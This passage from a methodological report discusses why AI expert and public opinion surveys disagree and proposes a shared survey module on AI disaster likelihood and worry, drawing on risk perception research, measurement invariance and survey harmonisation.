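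Answers depended more on whether respondents had thought about society as well as individuals. Among those who considered only effects on individuals, 62% agreed that AI has more benefits and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered society, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers. The interviews can't show that, because people explained themselves only after answering. Someone who already dislikes AI may bring up job losses to justify their answer.

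The firm also suggests that experts and the public disagree in surveys because they reason about different things, but its own data make it unlikely that the cause is whether they think about society or about themselves. In those data, which include no experts, people who thought about society were more negative, so this would make experts look more optimistic only if they were the ones thinking mainly of themselves. Pew's results are further evidence against this explanation, because the gap between experts and the public was large whether a question was about the United States or about the respondent personally.

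### What counts as a risk

"Risk" has a technical meaning that most people never use. In several branches of risk research, as *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* explains, it means an expected number of deaths, which is the probability of each kind of accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If there is a 1% chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2% chance of one that kills one person, the risk is

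0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07 deaths

The same work quotes an estimate that the worst reactor meltdown analysts normally consider would kill 50,000 people and has a 1-in-100-million chance of happening per reactor per year. That comes to 0.0005 expected deaths per reactor per year, about 2% of the average harm to health from reactor accidents. Measured by expected deaths, the worst meltdown is a small part of the risk of nuclear power, and an AI system that unfairly rejects thousands of job applicants poses no risk.

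The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that lay people judge risk by more than fatalities. The review *High impact low probability events* still presents this as the standard view and describes two factors behind lay people's judgements. "Dread risk" covers fear, catastrophic potential and an unfair split of risks and benefits, and "unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, hard to observe and slow to do harm.

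Much of the evidence came from a study that Slovic and colleagues published in 1985. They asked university students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business and professional club, and 15 risk experts to order 30 hazards, from spray cans to nuclear power, by the risk of dying. Everyone gave the least risky hazard a 10 and rated the others relative to it. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) reports that the experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the other groups. Slovic's team concluded that most experts, unlike lay people, equate risk with something like yearly fatalities.

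If that's right, experts and lay people read the same instruction differently. But Wright and colleagues point out that the conclusion rests on just 15 experts, who were unlikely to be expert in both mountain climbing and nuclear power. The instructions also didn't make it clear to the lay groups that death rates were the standard of accuracy. And when Slovic's team asked directly about qualities such as how voluntary or controllable each hazard was, experts and lay people gave similar answers.

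Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed all nine studies that had compared experts with the public, including one of computer scientists' views on the millennium bug. Most reported that experts judged risks differently, usually as smaller. But Rowe and Wright found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately, because the early studies had weak methods and the later ones didn't separate expertise from social and demographic factors that also affect how people judge risk. Pew's AI experts are mostly men, so their answers may reflect gender as well as expertise. Experts and the public may still differ, but the nine studies are poor evidence that expertise is the reason.

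In 2002, Wright and other colleagues asked life insurance underwriters and students more explicit questions about how likely various events were to kill people and how often each event was fatal to those it happened to. Both groups overestimated these figures, and the students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters'. The underwriters did better only on some comparisons between pairs of events. Spelling out the quantity may have removed a source of disagreement, but the study can't prove this because it used different people and hazards from Slovic's.

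*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* gives another explanation for the gaps between experts and the public. It argues that the two groups see risks in much the same way, except that experts judge the risks they are responsible for managing to be drastically smaller. If so, an AI developer's lack of worry comes from the job rather than from a technical reading of "risk".

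### How equal attitudes produce unequal answers

Specialists in psychological measurement describe how an attitude becomes an answer with a simple model:

answer = intercept + loading × attitude + error

The attitude is the hidden quantity the question is meant to measure. The loading is how much the answer rises when the attitude rises by one point. The intercept is whatever makes one group answer higher or lower than another with the same attitude, such as a more frightening picture of AI or a greater readiness to say "very concerned". The error is everything else that affects the answer, such as a slip of the finger, and it averages out over many people.

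Suppose experts and the public are equally worried about AI, with an average of 5 on the hidden scale, and the loading is 0.8 for both. The experts' intercept is 0.5 and the public's is 1.5. Their average answers on a seven-point scale are then

Experts: 0.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.5

Public: 1.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.5

Now suppose a pollster counts everyone who answers 5 or above as "worried". If each group's answers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.25, about two-thirds of the public and one-third of the experts count as worried. The gap is about 31 points, the same as Pew's gap on concern about job loss, even though the two groups in this example are equally worried.

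If two groups' answers have different loadings, a survey can show a gap opening between them even when their attitudes change by the same amount. Suppose the experts' answers follow 0.5 + 0.8 × worry and the public's follow 2.5 + 0.4 × worry, where 0.8 and 0.4 are the loadings. At a worry level of 5, both groups answer 4.5. If bad news raises everyone's worry to 7, the experts' average rises to 6.1 and the public's to 5.3. The pollster would report that experts are now more worried than the public, although the two groups are still equally worried. Careless answering lowers the loading, and it may have done so among the public in the German study by Brauner and colleagues.

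*Measurement invariance* means that the item relates to the attitude in the same way in both groups. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, quotes the formal definition:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answer, ξ is the attitude, g is the group and F is the distribution of answers. Once we know how worried somebody is, also knowing that they are an expert should not help us predict their answer.

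Nobody can test this with a single item. If the loadings are equal, then

gap in answers = gap in intercepts + loading × gap in attitudes

The survey gives one number, the gap in answers, and any mixture of the two terms on the right could have produced it.

Researchers can check whether experts and the public read a question alike by comparing the two groups' answers to several items about the same attitude. Suppose four items each have a loading of 0.8, and the public's average answer is 0.4 higher than the experts' on three of them and 1.4 higher on the fourth. A difference in attitude of 0.5 would explain a gap of 0.4 on every item (0.8 × 0.5). The extra 1.0 on the fourth item suggests that the groups read that item differently.

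### What the tests on AI scales found

The standard test fits the model to both groups at once, in three increasingly strict steps. *Configural* invariance requires the same items to belong together in both groups, *metric* invariance also requires equal loadings, and *scalar* invariance also requires equal intercepts. Comparing the groups' averages requires scalar invariance, at least for most of the items.

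Researchers measure how much worse the model fits after each step, often with the comparative fit index (CFI), for which 1 is a perfect fit. *Emotionally Vulnerable Subtype of Internet Gaming Disorder* (2025), a study of problematic AI use, applies the usual rule that the CFI should fall by no more than 0.010.

*Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2026) applied these tests to a 12-item scale of attitudes to AI, comparing 391 science and technology students with 529 humanities and social science students at a Chinese university.

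| Step | What must match | CFI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configural | Which items belong together | 0.948 |
| Metric | Loadings as well | 0.947 |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | 0.942 |

The drops are within the limit. The intercepts still differed on a stricter significance test (p = 0.021), so Li and colleagues claim only partial invariance between the disciplines. They found no significant difference in attitudes. This is mildly reassuring, but undergraduates with different majors are much more alike than AI researchers and the public are.

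*Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) reports full scalar invariance between science and non-science students, but its scale measures how students rely on AI, not what they think of it.

For *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale*, Çelik Demirci, Besalti and Kul (2026) asked trainee teachers six questions about their confidence in using AI. When they compared 700 who reported little or no knowledge of AI with 176 who reported moderate knowledge, the CFI fell by 0.009 at the metric step, just inside the limit. But some loadings in the low-knowledge group were negative, which means that more confident people in that group gave lower answers to those items.

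The team left out the 65 trainees who claimed in-depth knowledge, because 63% of them gave the maximum answer to all six questions. The scale measures confidence rather than worry, and the trainees rated their own knowledge. Still, the study shows that a scale can pass the usual cut-off and yet work quite differently in people who know less about AI.

There is also evidence that the kind of AI people have in mind can change the intercepts. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) tested a scale of perceived threat across three areas where AI might be used. The loadings were equal across the areas, but requiring all the intercepts to be equal made the fit significantly worse (p = 0.008). The fit was no longer significantly worse once the researchers let two intercepts differ. Two people who feel equally threatened by AI may therefore answer some items differently if one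 is thinking of AI in a hospital and the other of AI in a bank.

No published study appears to have tested an AI attitude or risk scale by comparing AI experts with the public. Pew's seven questions about concern could be a starting point. If one general level of worry drove all the answers, and the questions worked the same way in both groups, the gap between experts and the public should be fairly similar on each question. But experts were slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information, and the public was far more worried about job loss. Either the groups read some of the questions differently or the questions measure more than one attitude, and the published percentages can't show which.

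Even a successful test can't rule out a difference in reading that affects every item equally, because it only detects items that are out of line with the others. Different understandings of "AI", a word that appears in all the items, could easily have this effect. Suppose the public pictures a more dangerous kind of AI than experts do, and this raises its answers by 1.0 on all four items in the example above. A real difference in attitude of 1.25 would produce exactly the same pattern, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.0.

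### Asking people what they meant

*Think-aloud interviews* test how people read a question by asking them to say what they are thinking as they answer, or to explain afterwards what they took a word to mean. Researchers often use a handful of these interviews to check a new questionnaire. Çelik Demirci and colleagues, for example, tested theirs on 12 trainee teachers. A dozen interviews can reveal that someone thinks "AI" means robots, but they are too few to show how common that reading is.

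Chatbots could make larger samples possible. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation NORC, randomly assigned 1,800 people to chatbots that asked them to elaborate on their answers and sorted the responses into categories. Second Raven's interviews work similarly. In both cases, people may make up an explanation when asked for one, and explaining one answer may change how they answer the next question.

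People also use the same answer scale differently. Gary King and colleagues introduced anchoring vignettes in 2004 to deal with this. Respondents rate short descriptions of imaginary cases on the same scale as the main question. In the original study, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but the order reversed when King's team compared each person's answer with their ratings of the imaginary cases.

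In an AI survey, the vignette might describe a company whose software sorts job applications and sometimes rejects qualified people without telling them why. Suppose an expert rates their concern about the company 2 out of 5 and about job losses 3, while a member of the public answers 4 and 5. Their answers on job losses are two points apart, but both are more concerned about job losses than about the company, so King's method with a single vignette puts them in the same category. More vignettes would allow finer distinctions.

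The method assumes that each person applies the scale the same way to the vignette and the main question, and that everyone understands the vignette alike. The second assumption is doubtful when one group builds such software. If an expert gives the company a 2 because they know how to fix the fault, the correction will hide a real difference in concern. Vignettes also can't show what someone takes "AI" to mean in the main question, so the interviews are still needed.

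### Economists and other Americans

*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared a panel of 41 leading economists with representative samples of about 1,000 American households. On 19 policy statements, the shares of each group who agreed differed by an average of 35 percentage points. The gap fell only to 30 points when the public sample was restricted to Democrats with some trust in markets, whose political answers resembled the economists'.

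Lack of information didn't seem to be why the public disagreed with economic experts. When interviewers told a new sample that nearly all the experts favoured a carbon tax over fuel standards for cars, support for the tax rose from 23% to 26%. Agreement that share prices are hard to predict fell from 55% to 43% when people learned the experts' view.

Sapienza and Zingales suspected that economists read the statements more literally than the public did. Among economists, 92% agreed that the 2009 stimulus had reduced unemployment, but only 53% agreed that its benefits would exceed its costs. The public's figures were 46% and 43%, as if people had read both statements as saying the stimulus was a good idea. Sapienza and Zingales present this explanation as a hypothesis, since they didn't ask respondents how they read the statements.

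The researchers had better evidence that the public doubts assumptions economists take for granted. An economist who prefers a carbon tax probably assumes that the government will return the money. The researchers asked people who preferred fuel standards whether they would change their minds if the government promised to offset a petrol tax with cuts in their other taxes. Only 17% would. Of the rest, 51% said they wouldn't because they didn't trust the government to do it. Trust in government also predicted support for the tax among the public, but not among the economists.

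The researchers simplified the statements for the public, a flaw that bears directly on the study's conclusion. The appendix, *Economic Experts vs. Average Americans*, shows that only one of the 19 statements was identical for both groups.

| Statement | What only the economists read | Economists who agreed | Public who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market factors explain most changes in petrol prices | Nothing | 92% | 54% |
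| Very few investors can predict a share's daily movement | Investors with inside information don't count | 100% | 55% |
| Ending tax deductions on mortgages would improve people's financing decisions | Tax rates fall to compensate, and each income group pays the same as before | 89% | 36% |

The mortgage statement given to economists said that the government would give the money back, so they didn't have to assume it. The public's version didn't mention this, so at least part of that gap may come from the wording and not from how each group read it. But the gap was 38 points, slightly above the average, on the statement that was worded identically for both groups, so simplified wording is unlikely to explain everything.

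Experts and the public could read the same question about AI differently. An expert who says that AI will benefit the country may be assuming that companies will fix its faults and that the gains will reach most people. A member of the public may doubt both and answer "negative", even if they agree with the expert about what the technology can do.

### When the reading is the disagreement

When experts and the public read "risk" differently, the difference may be a real disagreement, and researchers who correct for it may remove what they set out to measure. Hansson's *Seven Myths of Risk* lists among the myths the ideas that "risk" must have a single, well-defined meaning and that the severity of a risk should be judged by weighting each outcome by its probability. If Hansson is right, a person who counts unfairness and loss of control as part of AI's risk disagrees with the expert about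 what matters, rather than misunderstanding the question.

The objection is right about some differences in reading but not others. If an expert calls AI safe while thinking of a spam filter, and a member of the public calls it dangerous while thinking of a superintelligence, they may agree about both systems. Telling each what the other meant would end the dispute. But if someone counts unfair hiring as a risk, telling them that "risk" means expected deaths might change their answer to that question without making them care less about unfair hiring.

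The economists' study shows how a follow-up question can help distinguish these cases. If the public had overlooked the possibility of a tax rebate, mentioning one should have changed most people's minds. But 83% kept their answer, often because they didn't believe the promise. Much of that gap therefore looks like a disagreement about whether to trust the government rather than about the economics of carbon taxes, and it would be wrong to report that the public rejects what economists know.

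## How to make expert and public surveys comparable

Most of the mismatches between expert and public surveys arose because different organisations wrote the questionnaires. Researchers who compare countries have had the same problem for decades. They address it through *harmonisation*, which means making answers from different surveys comparable. They can agree on shared questions before fieldwork or recode the answers afterwards.

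### Before fieldwork or afterwards

The European Social Survey (ESS), which had 28 member countries in 2024, harmonises its national surveys before fieldwork. Its director describes how in the interview *20 Years of the European Social Survey* (Fitzgerald and Aizpurua, 2024). A central team writes one questionnaire in British English, consults the national teams, tests the questions and adds notes for translators. It changes the wording between rounds only when it has to, because small changes can have a big effect on the results.

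The Survey Data Recycling project harmonises survey data after it has been collected. It combines 3,485 national surveys that 23 international projects ran between 1966 and 2017, as Wysmułek, Tomescu-Dubrow and Kwak (2021) describe in *Ex-post harmonization of cross-national survey data*. The projects hadn't designed their surveys to be combined, so their questions about trust, for example, had answer scales of different lengths. The team recoded all the answers about trust to a single 11-point scale.

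The choice of recoding rule matters most when the people being compared took different surveys, as experts and the public usually have. Tomescu-Dubrow reports that the team compared the trust scale with a second version based on how many people gave each answer. The two versions had an average correlation of 0.985 within a single survey, but a correlation of 0.881 across all 1,721 surveys pooled.

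Even nearly identical questions can produce different results. Aizpurua, Fitzgerald and colleagues compared four questions about religion in the European Social Survey and the European Values Study across 17 countries (*Exploring the feasibility of ex-post harmonisation of religiosity items*, 2022). The two questions about belonging to a religion matched on all 17 features they checked, and the other two matched on 94% and 88%. Answers were related to age, sex and education in similar ways in both surveys, but the shares of people giving each answer often differed. Only three of the 17 countries had similar fieldwork dates, sampling methods, sample sizes and response rates in both surveys. Surveys of AI experts and the public are much less alike than these two.

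### What recoding can't repair

The simplest way to recode is to stretch the shorter scale so that its ends match those of the longer one. A four-point scale scored 0, 1, 2, 3 becomes 0, 2, 4, 6 on a seven-point scale. Singh (2022), in *Harmonizing single-question instruments for latent constructs with equating*, points out that this corrects only for the number of answer options. If one question asks whether people are "passionate about" politics and another whether they are "interested in" it, fewer will agree with the first, however long the scales are. YouGov's and Quinnipiac's questions about AI and human survival both had four-step scales, so stretching would not change the 28-point difference between their results.

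Singh recommends a better method, called *equating*. Researchers run a split-ballot experiment with the two questions, then match the answers from each half by rank. If the most interested fifth chose "very interested" in one half and 4 or 5 out of 5 in the other, researchers treat those answers as equivalent in the recoding table. This worked well for two German questions about political interest.

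But equating assumes that both questions measure the same construct, and Singh warns that it can't correct for a difference in what they measure. Worry and probability are different constructs. Suppose 50 of 100 people are worried about an AI disaster, and 50 give it at least a 10% chance, but only 25 do both. Matching by rank would recode "worried" as "at least 10%" and "not worried" as "below 10%". That would be wrong for the 25 people who are worried but gave a lower chance, and for the 25 who aren't worried but gave at least 10%. The totals would be right, but half of the individual answers would be wrong.

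No formula can convert people's worry about AI into a probability, because worry also depends on how bad they think the outcome would be and how much risk they will accept. Researchers can learn people's probability estimates only by asking for them.

### A proposed common module

The University of Michigan's *Data Harmonization*, a chapter of guidelines for cross-cultural surveys, advises researchers to decide which items to standardise and to consider where local variations are needed. For AI surveys, a few shared questions would be enough, and each organisation could keep the rest of its questionnaire.

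The module below is a proposal. No survey organisation has adopted it, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Both groups would get every question, in this order, before any list of harms. Everyone would first read this definition:

> Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do tasks people normally have to think about, such as writing, recognising faces, making decisions or driving. Please include AI that people may build in the years a question covers.

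1. Over the next 20 years, do you think the impact of AI on [country] will be very positive, somewhat positive, equally positive and negative, somewhat negative, or very negative? (Or: not sure.)
   *If "equally positive and negative":* Do you expect AI to do a lot of good and a lot of harm, or not much of either?
2. What, if anything, worries you most about AI? (Blank box.)
3. The next two questions are about a disaster, anywhere in the world, that kills at least 1,000 people before the end of 2035 and that AI directly causes. Include disasters caused by AI's mistakes, by AI acting against people's wishes, or by people using AI to do harm. Don't include deaths in war.
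   - How likely is a disaster like this? Please type a number from 0% (impossible) to 100% (certain). You can use decimals. (Or: don't know.)
   - How worried are you about a disaster like this? Not at all, slightly, moderately, very or extremely. (Or: don't know.)

A random half of each group would answer the question about worry before the one about likelihood, so researchers could check whether estimating the likelihood first changes how worried people say they are.

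Experts should see the same definition of AI as the public, though some will find it crude. In 2024, Pew showed its definition only to the public. The definition here gives several examples because even chatbots, the most common first association with AI, came to mind first for fewer than a third of Americans.

The first question closely follows one Pew asked both groups in 2024, so Pew's results can serve as a baseline for measuring change. It asks about the country rather than about "you" because pensioners and engineers answer questions about themselves differently for reasons that have little to do with AI's dangers. It also keeps Pew's middle answer, since leaving it out would force many people to pick a side.

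The follow-up separates people who expect large effects in both directions from those who expect little to happen. This matters because experts and the public probably use the middle answer differently. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, a profile analysis by Bao, Calice and Brossard classed 45.9% of the public and 28.8% of AI scientists as "ambiguous".

The open question comes second because people might rate AI more negatively just after writing about their worries, and many would write about disasters if the disaster question came before it. The wording is close to that of the UCL survey, but "if anything" makes it easier to report no worries. The people who sort the answers into categories shouldn't know which group wrote them, and they should publish every category, since a theme such as losing control of AI can look rare when its answers are split among four of them.

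The disaster is much less severe than extinction so that asking for percentages might work. In the XPT's public survey, estimates of extinction risk fell sharply when the format changed and people saw examples of rare events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes a more general problem: people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them.

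The evidence that percentages suit both groups is better for more likely events. Dreksler and colleagues asked researchers and the public for percentages about subjective experience in AI, and the two groups gave similar forecasts. Their confidence in those forecasts was also almost identical, with medians of 51% and 52%. These results show that both groups can use percentages, but not that percentages work equally well for disasters.

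The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts and the public about a defined AI disaster, but its threshold was either 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The module uses only deaths, so that all respondents consider the same kind of harm. Its threshold of 1,000 deaths rules out a single plane crash, because no airliner carries that many people. Excluding war leaves out a danger that LEAP's experts mentioned often, but it avoids arguments about whether AI or the army using it caused the deaths.

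Researchers who need a question about extinction should ask about extinction and permanent disempowerment separately. They should also randomize the answer format, because nobody yet knows which format is best for such small probabilities.

### Whether to ask for a probability at all

Some researchers would leave out the likelihood question. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call subjective probabilities of AI catastrophe "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that forecasters can justify a probability with data from similar past events or with a reliable theory, but have neither for human extinction from AI. In the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

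A good track record also cannot settle whom to trust about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a number below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people make claims about the future anyway, and that words are worse than numbers. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) argues that common phrases for likelihood mean very different things to different people, and cites a study in which 23 NATO officers interpreted them. Numbers also make it possible to follow changes in a forecast. Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Metaculus users put the chance of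 an invasion at 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and about 70% on 11 February.

The Ukraine forecast is a weak answer to Narayanan and Kapoor because it is a single success on a question that had a clear answer within weeks. Hickman's point about language is much stronger when the aim is to compare two groups. If the public says 30% and experts say 10%, they disagree about the danger even if both numbers are badly wrong. Asked for words instead, both groups might answer "fairly likely" despite that disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers in public policy but not to forecasting as an academic activity, so their argument doesn't rule out asking about likelihood. It is, however, a good reason never to report the answer as the size of the risk.

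O'Donovan and colleagues object instead that asking researchers for probabilities hides their uncertainty and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The "don't know" box and the open question partly address this. If 40% of a group say they don't know, the median of the other 60% shouldn't represent the whole group. The objection still rules out making probability the only common measure. A survey with room for just one shared question should probably use the first.

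### Giving both questions to both groups

To explain gaps between older surveys that asked experts and the public different questions, researchers need a *bridging design* rather than a shared module. They randomly assign half of each group to answer the experts' original question and the other half to answer the public's.

Take the earlier pair of questions about false information, which ESPAI put to researchers and YouGov put to the public.

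| | Item A: how much concern false information deserves | Item B: how concerned you are about deepfakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 86% (2023) | Unknown |
| Public | Unknown | 81% (2026) |

A bridging survey would ask experts and the public the same two questions at the same time. Researchers could then measure the gap between the groups on each question and how much changing the question affects each group's answers.

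The design also tests whether the change of question affects both groups equally. If it does, the gap is the same on either question, and a recoding table based on the public's answers could work for experts too. The quantity to estimate is

[E(A) − E(B)] − [P(A) − P(B)]

With 500 people in each cell and about half of them choosing the worried answer, each percentage has a variance of 0.25/500. The four cells are independent, so their variances add up, and the 95% margin of error is

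1.96 × √(4 × 0.25/500) = 1.96 × 0.0447 ≈ 0.088

or about 9 percentage points. Suppose item B raises the worried share by 20 points among the public and 25 points among experts. The 5-point difference is well within the margin, so it could easily be chance. Even a true difference of 9 points would stand out from chance only about half the time. Weighting the public sample would make the margin wider still.

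The margin of error for each simpler comparison, such as the gap between experts and the public on item A, is about 6 points. A bridging survey of this size is therefore precise enough to explain a gap of 30 or 40 points but not to settle small differences. Surveying more of the public would reduce the margin on the difference between the two effects, but with 500 experts per cell, it would stay above 6 points even if every adult in the country took part.

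Both items also need answers in the same unit. If item A asks for a probability and item B asks about worry, researchers have to choose cut-offs, such as "10% or more" and "very worried", before they see the results. Even then, the two items measure different things, so it is better to report the gap between experts and the public on each item and not subtract one item's results from the other's.

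### Reporting the gap

Journalists and researchers can avoid many of the mistakes in earlier comparisons without running a new survey. Four rules would cover most cases:

- Print both question wordings, with their answer options, beside any gap.
- Name the judgement people made, such as likelihood or worry. "Views on AI" is too vague.
- Give the "don't know" share for each group, and the gap with and without those people.
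- Compare surveys from the same country and about the same time, or say that they don't match.

The AI Index reported a 50-point gap "on jobs alone". Under these rules, it would have reported that 73% of US experts and 23% of US adults told Pew in 2024 that AI would have a positive impact on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. Readers would be less likely to mistake this longer version for a forecast of unemployment.

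*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a good example of the first rule. It quotes the original ESPAI question in full and lists the differences between the surveys beside the two medians. Roser puts the old wording of Pew's question and the surveys' fieldwork dates in endnotes, where they are less visible but readers can still check them.

Aizpurua and colleagues counted surveys as close in time if their fieldwork was less than a year apart. That limit is reasonable for surveys about religion but too loose for surveys about AI, because the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 percentage points in the eight months to August 2023. It would be safer to run the expert and public surveys within the same month or two.

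Researchers can sometimes match countries using data they already have. O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers worldwide with the UK public, but about 414 of those researchers worked in the UK. A UK-only percentage would have had a margin of error of about 5 points, which is small compared with the 39-point gap between the two groups on whether AI has more benefits than risks.

### What comparability costs

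ESPAI has kept its questions almost unchanged since 2016, and replacing them would make it much harder to tell whether researchers have changed their minds. Adding the module to the end of an existing survey avoids this problem, but earlier questions could then influence the answers, and any list of harms would have to be moved after the module.

If an organisation has to change a method or a question, it can run the old and new versions together once. The ESS planned to do this in its twelfth round as it gave up face-to-face interviews. Half of the respondents in each country would talk to an interviewer and the other half would fill in the survey themselves, so that the ESS could measure how much the change affected answers to each question.

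Experts' time is the hardest requirement to reduce. Most of the researchers ESPAI contacted in 2023 didn't take part, even though they were offered payment. The two expert cells of the bridging design need 1,000 people, nearly as many as Pew's entire expert sample. They would take up 36% of ESPAI's 2,778 respondents, which is feasible because AI Impacts already gives most questions to a random fraction of them. Halving the 9-point margin would take four times as many people in every cell, or 4,000 experts, more than have ever responded to ESPAI. Bridging is therefore worth doing for a few widely quoted gaps, but doing it for every question would take too much of experts' time.

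Shared wording may also suit neither group. An AI researcher might want to know which systems a question covers and how the disaster would happen, while someone who has never used a chatbot might struggle to put any number on the risk. Adding detail for the researcher makes the question harder for everyone else and may raise the estimates people give, as naming a mechanism seems to have done in ESPAI.

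AI Impacts tests its questions with think-aloud interviews. Anyone using the module should do so too, with both experts and members of the public, before fieldwork. They could also add vignettes to check whether "very worried" means the same thing to both groups. If the public keeps reading "AI directly causes" as "AI is involved in", the wording needs to change for both groups, because giving the public a simpler version would bring back the problem the module is meant to solve.
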